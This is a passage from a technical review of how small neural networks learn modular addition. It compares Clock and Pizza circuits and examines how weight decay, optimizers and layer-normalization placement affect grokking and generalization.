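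ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately. Two of them give an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates gives roughly the cosine of the full sum, and doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The resulting score for a candidate answer c is

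$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is small when a and b lie almost opposite each other.

One of the trained Pizza networks relied on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. In 30 + 4, the numbers differ by 26. At frequency 17, that difference becomes 442 steps around a circle of 59, or seven turns and 29 steps. The extra 29 steps are almost exactly half a turn, so the signal at that frequency nearly vanishes. The table compares this pair with 17 + 17, which has the same answer, by applying the formula to both with all three frequencies at equal strength.

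| | 30 + 4 | 17 + 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at frequency 17 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Signal at frequency 3 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Signal at frequency 44 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Score of the right answer, 34 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Highest score of a wrong answer | 0.82 | 1.94 |

The other two frequencies rescue the answer, but the gap shrinks from 1.06 to 0.07. The Clock would give both pairs the larger gap.

As a further remedy, each of the trained network's three main circles had a companion circle at double the frequency, where points nearly opposite on the main circle almost coincide. Averaging on the companion circle gives the full summed angle without absolute values. In a network 600 epochs into training, removing a companion lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. By the end of training, the companions hardly mattered, since the three main circles reached 99.7% without them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight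 decay had pruned them.

### Telling the two apart

The most direct evidence comes from keeping a single circle of the embedding and deleting the rest. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weaker evidence for the Clock than it looks, because the formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that Clock terms explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits built from the Pizza formula. A better check is how much the Pizza terms improve a fit that already includes the Clock terms. They raised the fraction of variance explained by 0.19 for the artificial Pizza logits and by at most 0.0012 for the networks trained in that study.

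Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. For one, distance irrelevance, they calculate how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, average this over all differences, and divide by the variation over all pairs. The result is low if this difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza. The example networks scored 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

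Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. If the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the response to a depends on the embedding of b, so the responses generally differ. The same two networks scored 0.99 and 0.33.

### Attention strength and width

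With the embedding width fixed at 128, the trained networks shifted fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate increased. In a second set of runs, with widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention, because a head assigns only one number to each position however wide the network is. They did not test this explanation separately.

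After several attempts with ordinary learned attention at a width of 1,024, the researchers got a network that met their definition of a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This network's attention could depend on the input, but the network behaved as if its attention were fixed. In another run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded.

Constant attention does not strictly require the Pizza either. With an odd modulus, no midpoint lands exactly on the center, so a large enough MLP could scale every midpoint out to the circle. But it would have to scale those closest to the center about 38 times, which takes large weights, while the Pizza only needs absolute values. The attention rate therefore affects which solution is easy to reach in training more than which ones the network can represent.

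### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem about a large modulus into problems about smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

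A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split like this, but each frequency still narrows down the candidates. At frequency 17, the closest neighbors of 34 on the circle are 20, 27, 41 and 48. Other frequencies separate them, as in the transformer trained modulo 113. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbors an approximate coset, after the exact cosets in the theorem.

In their main measurement, they fitted the input to each first-layer MLP neuron's ReLU with a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, both at the same frequency. When they replaced the neurons with these fits, the networks still got every answer right across a wide range of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fits also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

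They also counted the frequencies in trained networks and found that the number grew roughly logarithmically for moduli from single digits to several thousand. Their theorem, whose derivation uses approximations, offers an explanation. If a network picks about ln n frequencies at random for modulus n (about 4 for n = 59), there is at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 16% below the right one. Other explanations are possible, since any account in which a few frequencies give an adequate margin would also predict slow growth.

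The unification's weak point is that it rules out little. McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that any neuron that follows a sine wave responds to an approximate coset, so the central theorem holds for the Clock, the Pizza and any other method built from waves. The empirical support comes from the fits, which are evidence against a lookup table or the scalar solution, but not evidence that the Clock and the Pizza combine their angles in the same way. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features.

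### The topological comparison

In December 2025, much the same team argued for the stronger claim that constant and learned attention produce the same circuit (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and treated the inputs to each group's ReLUs as a cloud of 3,481 points, one for each pair of numbers.

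They prove that if each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, the shape of this cloud depends on the waves' phases. When the two waves in each neuron have the same phase, the cloud is a flat disc made of the Pizza's midpoints (up to scale). When the phases are independent, the cloud is a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. The Clock's circle cannot occur at this point in the network because it requires products.

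Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group they examined, so the supposed Clock also had a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. If the phases are equal, this pair should have a = b. By a standard measure, the distributions of these pairs were about 0.03 apart for the two kinds of attention, while networks that received the two embeddings side by side were 0.17 to 0.20 from either. The researchers also counted holes in the point clouds, which distinguishes discs, circles and tori, and found mostly discs in the first layer for both kinds of attention.

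However, the same study contains evidence of a difference. When the researchers recomputed gradient symmetricity over all combinations of inputs and answers, the two kinds of attention were 0.77 apart, which they label a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, the figure was 0.21. They also report that some neurons under learned attention receive a product term, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. The networks with learned attention were also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight-decay penalty of the others.

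One of the original results is also hard to reconcile with a shared disc. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. A network that works from midpoints would normally do worse when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. A small product term might make up for this, but we can't tell from its share of the variance how much the output depends on it. Removing the product terms from the published Clock network and measuring its logits again would test this directly.

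### Networks or descriptions

The Chinese remainder account mostly concerns the level at which an algorithm is described. McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier work used the word for the computation at a single frequency. On their definition, two networks can share an algorithm even if one multiplies and the other averages. The topological comparison makes a claim about the networks themselves, that learned attention does not produce the Clock's circle before the MLP. Its evidence for this is good, but it is weaker on whether the remaining differences between the networks matter, and its own measurements suggest that some do.

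Later papers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) credits the 2025 work with unifying all known addition algorithms, while *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists angle addition, the Pizza and the approximate remainder theorem as separate algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as a Clock.

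### How strongly the architecture determines the solution

Other architectural choices had clearer effects than attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side had much higher distance irrelevance than those that received their sum, and their embeddings were less likely to form circles. Giving a and b separate embedding tables but still adding the embeddings made little difference, so the addition itself was responsible. A neuron that receives the two embeddings side by side can weight them differently and give the two waves separate phases. This is why Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in these networks and discs in the others.

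The number of layers before the output affects how many frequencies the trained network uses. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer used all the available frequencies, while adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful. They say they don't know why. The squared-weight calculation for rotations may explain this. An embedding adds one weight matrix, and in that calculation the full set of frequencies had the lowest total squared weight with two matrices in a row, while five frequencies had a lower total than the full set with three.

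In these experiments, the architecture changed how the network combined angles, how evenly it handled different pairs and how many frequencies it used, but all the networks that researchers decoded used waves. This agreement is partly due to how the networks were selected. Zhong and colleagues compared Clocks and Pizzas only among networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were 34% of their successful one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks included some with embeddings shaped like lines and three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left their algorithms for future work. Fits by McCracken and colleagues suggest that waves are also common in deeper networks, but these networks were trained with much weaker weight decay, so they may not include the kinds that Zhong and colleagues set aside.

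## Weight decay: memorizing against general solutions

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition soon got all its training sums right, but needed thousands more steps to get new sums right. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delay in 2021 and called it grokking. The delay is surprising because the training loss is already close to zero when accuracy on new examples starts to rise.

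*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to two circuits, parts of the network's weights that each carry out one computation. One stores the training answers, and the other computes them using a general rule. Both fit the training set, so training accuracy doesn't favor either, but weight decay can.

### Logits per unit of norm

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, but larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even when the model already gets every training answer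 right.

They calculate the best balance in a simplified model, in which both circuits produce the same logits on the training set. Let w be a circuit's strength and P the norm it needs at strength 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by $c^\kappa$, so a circuit of strength w needs a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The penalty for the two circuits together is then proportional to

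$$P_{\text{gen}}^2\, w_{\text{gen}}^{2/\kappa} + P_{\text{mem}}^2\, w_{\text{mem}}^{2/\kappa},$$

while the cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the two strengths. If κ is less than 2, the penalty is lowest when each strength is proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. In the researchers' simulation κ is 1.2 and the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm, so the general circuit should be eight times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the general circuit should take over completely. Longer chains of weights favored concentration in the example with ten identical features for the same reason.

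The general circuit's greater efficiency causes a delay only if that circuit also grows more slowly. In the simulation, each circuit's strength was the product of two numbers, and the gradient for each number was proportional to the other. One of the general circuit's numbers started at 0.005 and the memorizing circuit's corresponding number started at 1, so the general circuit grew far more slowly. The memorizing circuit grew first, and the general circuit began to replace it around step 2,500. When the general circuit needed twice the memorizing circuit's norm instead of half, it never grew. When both circuits started with the same numbers, there was no delay.

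A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 followed a similar course. By step 200, it fitted the training set perfectly and its norm had peaked. The norm then fell, the test loss began to drop around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit develops slowly in real networks.

### The critical dataset size

The general circuit's advantage depends on the number of training examples. Adding an example to a trained network's training set requires extra weight only if the network gets that example wrong. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new sum wrong, so its norm has to keep growing with the training set, while the rotation algorithm gets every new sum right and keeps the same norm.

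With only a few examples, a circuit that memorizes them should need a smaller weight norm than one that implements the general rule. At some larger, critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Stronger weight decay penalizes both more, so Varma and colleagues predicted that it would not change the critical size. But stronger decay also leads to smaller logits, so the prediction holds only if both circuits' norms grow with the logits in the same proportion, as they do in the simplified model.

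To measure the efficiency of memorizing alone, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on random answers, which follow no rule. For the general circuit, they trained on large sets of real sums and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves of the rotation algorithm. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the general networks did not. Individual runs varied widely, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones. The researchers suspect that random starting weights produce different versions of each circuit, for example with different sets of frequencies.

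### Losing the general solution

If the argument is right, a network can lose a general solution it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks still got every sum in it right, but their accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. The researchers call this ungrokking. Final accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. Similar experiments on nine other tasks often gave the same result, though in a few the transition point shifted with the strength of weight decay.

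The network started these runs with the rule, and every remaining example was consistent with it. Training still moved away from the rule because, with weight decay, a table for a few hundred sums has a lower total loss than a rule that covers every sum.

Random starting weights can cause a different failure on the same small datasets. Varma and colleagues found that networks that started from the general solution always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore failed to find a solution that was better by the training objective.

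Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory allows a network to end up with a mixture of both or with mostly one. To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with partial generalization, which they call semi-grokking, and one of these reached a test accuracy of 83%.

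This is weaker evidence than ungrokking. Only 3% of the runs clearly ended in a mixture, and the researchers guess that many of the partial cases would have generalized fully with more training. One network trained on 1,532 sums stayed at about 55% accuracy for 10 million epochs before reaching 100%. Mixtures also fit the simplified model poorly if κ is large, which it may be here because the longest path through this transformer crosses six weight matrices. But real circuits need not produce identical logits on every training example, which may allow them to coexist.

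The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that began with the general solution had about 70% accuracy after further training on 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network that began with random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

### Too little and too much decay

The efficiency argument implies that, on a large enough training set, the general circuit has the advantage at any decay strength above zero, but experiments show a lower limit. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (not the Varma of the 2023 paper), trained 210 four-layer transformers on half of all sums modulo 97, using 13 decay strengths. Almost none generalized at the weakest settings, and the threshold estimated from a fitted curve is 0.0158 (95% confidence interval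 0.0109 to 0.0200). At strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, at least 90% generalized, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as decay increased.

At a decay of 10, training failed and all attention heads had identical patterns. Verma gives a simple proof that strong enough decay must cause a failure of this kind. Once the penalty is large enough, a network with very small weights has a lower total loss than any network that solves the task.

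The lower threshold may be a time limit. The rate at which decay shrinks weights is proportional to its strength, so weak decay may not remove the memorizing circuit before the run ends. Verma derives the threshold as

$$\lambda_c = \frac{-\ln(1-r)}{\eta\, s\, T},$$

where η is the learning rate, T the length of training, r the fraction of the excess norm that has to disappear, and s a correction factor for AdamW. With 20,000 epochs, a learning rate of 0.001, an r of 99% and an s of 18.6 measured in one run, the threshold is 0.0124. Training for twice as long would halve it.

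The formula is only a rough guide. With an r of 90%, it gives a threshold of 0.0062, outside the confidence interval. With the original 99% and 10,000 epochs, it gives 0.025, but Verma found a threshold of 0.0077 in transformers of the same size trained for that long on four modular operations. The measured training times are better evidence for a time limit, because reducing the decay by a factor of 20, from 2.0 to 0.1, made networks take 13 times as long to generalize. Verma also fits these times with a curve that becomes infinite at 0.0158, but the fit takes the threshold as given and uses only a few decay strengths.

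Very long training can also undo generalization at moderate decay strengths. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs with decay between 0.1 and 2.0, and four did not keep generalizing. In one long run, test accuracy fell to 46%. The efficiency argument doesn't predict this, because the training set stayed the same.

### The range depends on the network and optimizer

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 20% of the sums modulo 97. For a four-layer MLP trained with SGD, only a narrow range of weight decay was useful. At a decay of 0.00001, none of three runs generalized within 400,000 steps. At 0.0001, all three did, on average 220,000 steps after fitting the training set, and at 0.001 the delay was about 25,000 steps. At 0.002, no run fit the training set.

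They describe this narrow range as a general finding, but it did not appear in their one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. That model failed to generalize at a weight decay of 0.01 and generalized in all three runs at every setting they tried from 0.1 to 5.0. They call 5.0 the best setting because the average delay was 24,000 steps there and 44,000 at 1.0. But in separate experiments with five runs per setting, the average delay was 50,800 steps at both, so it is unclear which value is best.

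The decay values in these experiments are not directly comparable, partly because each update multiplies the decay by the learning rate. The table shows the settings at which most or all runs generalized.

| Network | Optimizer | Learning rate | Decay | Shrinkage per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma's transformer | AdamW | 0.001 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.01% to 0.2% |
| Manir and Rupa's transformer | AdamW | 0.001 | 0.1 to 5.0 | 0.01% to 0.5% |
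| Manir and Rupa's MLP | SGD | 0.03 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0003% to 0.003% |

At the top of their weight decay ranges, Manir and Rupa's transformer has 5,000 times the decay of their MLP, but only about 170 times the shrinkage per update. The MLP was also trained with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. Standard versions of SGD apply momentum to the decay as well. At the setting used here, this makes the MLP's decay ten times as strong and reduces the ratio to about 17.

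AdamW accounts for some of the remaining difference. With SGD, the gradient's contribution to each update shrinks as the loss falls, so even a weak decay eventually matters. AdamW's rescaling keeps the updates large, so the decay has to be stronger to compete with them.

The two transformers are easier to compare, but their training still differed. Verma used batches of 512, which gives nine or ten updates per epoch, while Manir and Rupa used the whole training set for every update. Manir and Rupa also trained on far fewer examples, which usually lengthens the delay. Unlike the MLP, both transformers use layer normalization, which changes the effect of shrinking a weight matrix. The threshold also depended heavily on the architecture in Verma's experiments. It was 0.0511 for an MLP and 0.0365 for an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences. A decay value that works in one experiment is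 therefore a poor guide to what will work in another.

Weight decay also complicates Manir and Rupa's results on depth and activation functions. Their four-layer MLPs never generalized with a width of 256 and a decay of 0.002, while two-layer networks usually did. Eight-layer networks with normalization and skip connections, which let activations bypass a layer, generalized in three of five runs. But with a width of 512, a higher learning rate and a decay of 0.0005, all five four-layer networks generalized, so depth alone did not cause the failure. At the stronger decay, networks with ReLU activations generalized in two of five runs, while those with GELU, a smooth activation function, never did. At the weaker decay, the ReLU networks took about four times as long to generalize as the GELU networks.

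### A common weight norm

Manir and Rupa also recorded the root mean square of the weights, a measure of their typical size, when test accuracy reached 99%. In five networks of width 512, it was between 0.016 and 0.025, with an average of 0.0219. In a sixth network, of width 256, it was 0.0695. They conclude that the general solution becomes accessible below a certain norm, set mainly by the network's width.

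However, weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, not their average. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the total norm based on each network's dimensions.

| Network | Decay | Root mean square per weight | Total norm, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP, width 256 | 0.002 | 0.0695 | 30 |
| Four-layer MLP | 0.0005 | 0.0236 | 25 |
| Four-layer MLP | 0.001 | 0.0225 | 24 |
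| Four-layer MLP with ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.0219 | 23 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.0254 | 46 |
| Transformer | 5.0 | 0.0160 | 29 |

By total norm, the unusual network is the transformer with weaker decay rather than the narrow network. Each setting was run only once, which is not enough to establish which measure matters or whether there is a common threshold.

They also don't show that a low norm causes generalization. If the general circuit is more efficient, the norm will fall as that circuit replaces the memorizing one, so the low norm could be a result of the replacement. Testing this would require holding the norm at different levels during training and seeing whether the general circuit still develops.

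### Generalization without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues, among others, observed grokking without it. Grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits.

Lyu and Li (2019) gave theoretical support for this by proving that once a homogeneous network fits its training set, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to increase its normalized margin, even with no penalty on the weights. The normalized margin is closely related to efficiency, and it is what weak weight decay maximizes in the theorem on modular addition. But the process is slow with plain gradient descent, because raising the margin from 10 to 20 makes the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits about 22,000 times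 smaller.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues showed in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can stop the process entirely. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves exactly 1. At a margin of 17, the exponential of each wrong answer's logit is about 0.00000004 times that of the right answer, so it can disappear from the total that softmax divides by. The right answer then gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss is exactly zero. The gradient no longer pushes the right answer's logit up, and learning stalls. The researchers call this softmax collapse.

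They found that, after fitting the training set, networks without weight decay mostly lowered the loss by scaling up their existing weights. This raises the logits without changing any answers, and eventually leads to softmax collapse. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a slower-growing function prevented the collapse, and networks then generalized without weight decay. Removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights also worked, and networks generalized quickly. Manir and Rupa also say this method greatly speeds up generalization.

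These results imply that weight decay also keeps the logits small enough for training to continue. They also suggest why training can favor the general solution without decay. If an update cannot simply enlarge the existing weights, it has to lower the loss by changing their direction, which means finding a larger margin at roughly the same norm, and this again favors efficient circuits. The experiment with modified softmax is harder to explain this way because the weights can still grow. In that case, the preference for the general solution probably comes from gradient descent itself.

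The architecture may also be able to serve the same purpose as weight decay. Verma cites a 2026 study by Yıldırım in which making a transformer's attention uniform let it avoid grokking's delay without weight decay.

### The optimizer's effect on the solution

The choice of optimizer can influence what a network learns as well as how quickly. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on speed. They also argue that judging a network by the functions its architecture can represent is misleading, because the optimizer affects which of those functions training can reach.

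One of their examples compares SGD and AdamW with a third optimizer, Shampoo. AdamW rescales the update to each weight using only that weight's past gradients, while Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different weights are related. Pascanu and colleagues used each optimizer to train a small network on three versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one after another. Each version had its pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. The network trained with Shampoo ended with the highest average accuracy across the three versions, which the researchers attribute to less forgetting of the earlier ones. Its hidden activations also varied along fewer directions, even though all three networks started from the same weights.

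Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to SGD and AdamW treating weights separately, so that several weights may all move to correct the same error. Together they would overshoot, and later corrections would spread the representation over more directions than necessary. The experiment doesn't test this mechanism directly, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods. In a related experiment, however, Adam still forgot more than Shampoo after its learning rate was lowered, so large steps are unlikely to explain the difference.

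In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared networks at the same training loss, instead of after the same number of steps, to separate out the effect of training speed. The effects of the learning rate then largely disappeared, but changing how strongly the optimizer rescales each weight's update still affected how updates were distributed within the network.

Neither paper identifies the algorithms its networks learned. In modular addition, where this is possible, Manir and Rupa found that five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the strength of the transformer's embedding, compared with about 75% in their MLPs. They suggest that attention makes the embedding more concentrated. But they trained the transformer with AdamW and the MLPs with SGD, so the optimizer may explain some of the difference.

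## Layer normalization: where it is placed and what that changes

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer without layer normalization. Singh and colleagues added it at different points in that transformer and compared how soon each version generalized. They kept the original task, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, trained each version for 10,000 epochs, and averaged the main comparison over five random seeds.

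### Six placements

Attention computes queries, keys and values from the same input, so normalization can apply to some of these and not others.

| Input normalized | Generalization on new sums | Periodic structure in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | Yes |
| Queries, keys and values | Slightly faster than with none | Yes |
| MLP, queries, keys and values | Second fastest of the four main versions | Yes |
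| MLP only | Fastest | Yes |
| Values only | Much faster than with none, slower than MLP only | Not reported |
| Queries and keys only | None within 10,000 epochs | Not reported |

This order doesn't match how quickly the networks fit their training examples. Results with RMSNorm were very similar, as were results with three-layer transformers.

Singh and colleagues measured periodic structure by taking the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix and dividing the variance between frequencies by the variance within them. They treat a ratio of 1 or more as clear periodic structure. All four versions they measured reached it, and those that generalized earlier reached it earlier. Placement therefore seems to affect how fast the network learns more than the kind of solution it learns. But the Clock and the Pizza both put numbers on circles in the embedding, so we can't tell from this ratio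 whether placement changes how the network combines the angles.

### The length of the MLP's input

Singh and colleagues suggest that, without normalization, the MLP can fit training examples by relying on the length of its input vector. The rotation algorithm depends on the vector's direction, so using length would be a shortcut that helps only on the training set. Normalizing the MLP's input removes the shortcut, while normalizing the values removes part of it, because attention adds its output to the stream that the MLP receives.

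They tested this in the network without normalization by dividing each MLP input by its length and measuring the training loss again, without training on the result. The loss was much higher than usual. It rose while the network was memorizing and fell as the network began to generalize. In the version with normalized values, the loss did not rise during memorization.

This test could raise the loss even if the lengths of the inputs didn't distinguish one example from another. If every input had a length of exactly 10, the test would divide each one by 10. Ignoring biases, this would also divide a ReLU MLP's output by 10, which would probably raise the loss. The result therefore shows that the MLP depends on the usual size of its input, but not that it uses differences in length to store answers. Rescaling every input to the average length would separate the two.

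Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, rescaled the residual stream to length 1 at every step and also limited the size of the logits. On modular addition, training and test accuracy then rose together from the start. When the task was combining permutations of five objects, the same network fit its training set perfectly but never generalized, so a network can memorize without using vector length, at least on that task.

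Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested the parts of Yildirim's method separately. Like Yildirim, they trained networks on addition modulo 113, with ten runs per setting and up to 50,000 epochs per run. For the runs with weight decay, the table gives the number that exceeded 95% test accuracy and the average epoch at which they did.

| Unembedding weights | Logits multiplied by | Free vector length | Length fixed at 1 |
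|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 2 of 10, epoch 44,100 | 10 of 10, epoch 4,500 |
| Free | 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 21,900 | 10 of 10, epoch 2,760 |
| Normalized | 1 | 10 of 10, epoch 24,680 | 10 of 10, epoch 660 |
| Normalized | 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 9,420 | 10 of 10, epoch 820 |

Fixing the length made learning 8 to 37 times faster in these settings. But when Hampton and colleagues turned off both weight decay and the normalization of the unembedding weights, none of the fixed-length networks generalized. Fixing the length also changes the size of the vector that reaches the unembedding, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit comes from removing a shortcut or from better-scaled logits.

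In one setting without weight decay, all ten networks with fixed length generalized, but none of the ten with ordinary layer normalization did, and none of the ten with RMSNorm. Layer normalization and RMSNorm both include learned gains, which let the network change the scale after normalizing.

### How sharply attention focuses

The failure with normalized queries and keys needs a different explanation. Longer embeddings give larger dot products between queries and keys, which makes attention sharper. Singh and colleagues argue that normalization stops the network from using embedding length to control this sharpness. They measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is 0 when all attention goes to one token and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. Entropy was lower with normalized queries and keys than without normalization, meaning attention was more concentrated.

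The change in scale may explain why. With a gain of 1, layer normalization gives every 128-number vector a length of about 11.3. If the embeddings previously had a length of 1, the query and key inputs would both become about 11.3 times longer, and the scores 128 times larger. The network could compensate by shrinking its query and key matrices or the gains, so it can still represent soft attention, but training may take longer to find it.

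Singh and colleagues measured entropy but did not set it directly. Yildirim set it in the uniform-attention experiment that Verma cites, by replacing all the attention scores with zeros so that each of the three tokens received a third of the attention. With layer normalization in place, every run reached a peak test accuracy of 100%, without the usual delay. Hampton and colleagues found that uniform attention also sped up their network without normalization.

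These results support the claim that sharp attention slows learning, but they count against part of the reasoning behind it. Singh and colleagues say that low-entropy attention hurts because attention has to compute the trigonometric products of the rotation algorithm. But networks with uniform attention, which can't compute any products, still generalize quickly. A simpler explanation is that a head focused on *a* passes on almost nothing about *b*.

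The model that normalizes all three attention inputs (queries, keys and values) generalized slightly sooner than the one with no normalization, presumably because normalizing the values helped slightly more than normalizing the queries and keys hurt.

### Learning rate, weight decay and output scale

Singh and colleagues also varied the optimizer settings, but only in the network without normalization. It generalized faster when they raised the learning rate and kept weight decay fixed, and also when they strengthened weight decay and kept the learning rate fixed. These tests aren't fully separate, because raising the learning rate also makes the decay shrink the weights faster.

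A third setting multiplies the network's logits by a constant, α. Kumar and colleagues used it in 2023 to support the idea that grokking is a switch from "lazy" learning to learning new features. In lazy learning, a network fits the data while its internal features barely change, and a large α is supposed to make learning lazier. To keep the updates the same size, they divided the learning rate by α². This is right for SGD with squared error, where the gradient grows as α².

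With cross-entropy, the gradient grows roughly in proportion to α, and AdamW's rescaling cancels most of that growth. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore changes both the size of the updates and the strength of the weight decay. When Singh and colleagues divided the learning rate this way, a larger α delayed generalization, but when they kept the learning rate constant, a larger α sped it up. The delay in this transformer is therefore poor evidence for a lazy phase.

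They also found that features changed throughout training, and that networks that generalized sooner also compressed their features into fewer directions sooner. This held across layer normalization placements and weight decay strengths, but it doesn't establish that compression causes generalization. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), 87% of the embedding's compression came before generalization in a transformer without normalization, compared with 25% in one with normalization.

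The placement study's stated limits are that it covers only modular addition with adaptive optimizers and does not test every placement. It also compares placements at only one learning rate and one decay strength. Normalization changes the size of activations and gradients, so some placements may simply suit those settings better.

### Weight decay on weights whose scale doesn't matter

Where normalization cancels the scale of a weight matrix W, it also changes what weight decay does. For any positive constant c, L(cW) = L(W), where L is the loss without any penalty. Such a matrix is called scale-invariant. Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

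$$\nabla L(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(W).$$

Doubling W therefore halves its gradient. The gradient is also perpendicular to W, because moving along W only changes its size, which can't affect the loss.

Now write W as ρΘ, where ρ is its length and Θ its direction, with length 1. With learning rate η, a step of SGD moves W by η∇L(Θ)/ρ. Dividing by ρ again gives the change in direction:

$$\Delta\Theta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\rho^2}\,\nabla L(\Theta).$$

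Only the direction of W affects the output, so the effective learning rate with SGD is η/ρ², where η is the learning rate and ρ is the length of W. With Adam, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, it is η/ρ. Halving the length of W therefore makes the effective learning rate four times as high with SGD and twice as high with Adam. Van Laarhoven (2017) derived both formulas in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*.

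Weight decay multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength. This changes ρ but not Θ. Shrinking W can bring the penalty toward zero without changing any output, whether the network uses a table of memorized answers or a general rule, so for these weights the penalty doesn't favor the more efficient circuit.

Decay still matters because it keeps learning from slowing down. A step perpendicular to W makes W slightly longer, so without decay ρ keeps growing and the effective learning rate falls. With decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance. If g is the length of ∇L(Θ), the balance for SGD is

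$$\rho^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\rho^2 + \frac{\eta^2 g^2}{\rho^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\eta g}{\rho^2} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

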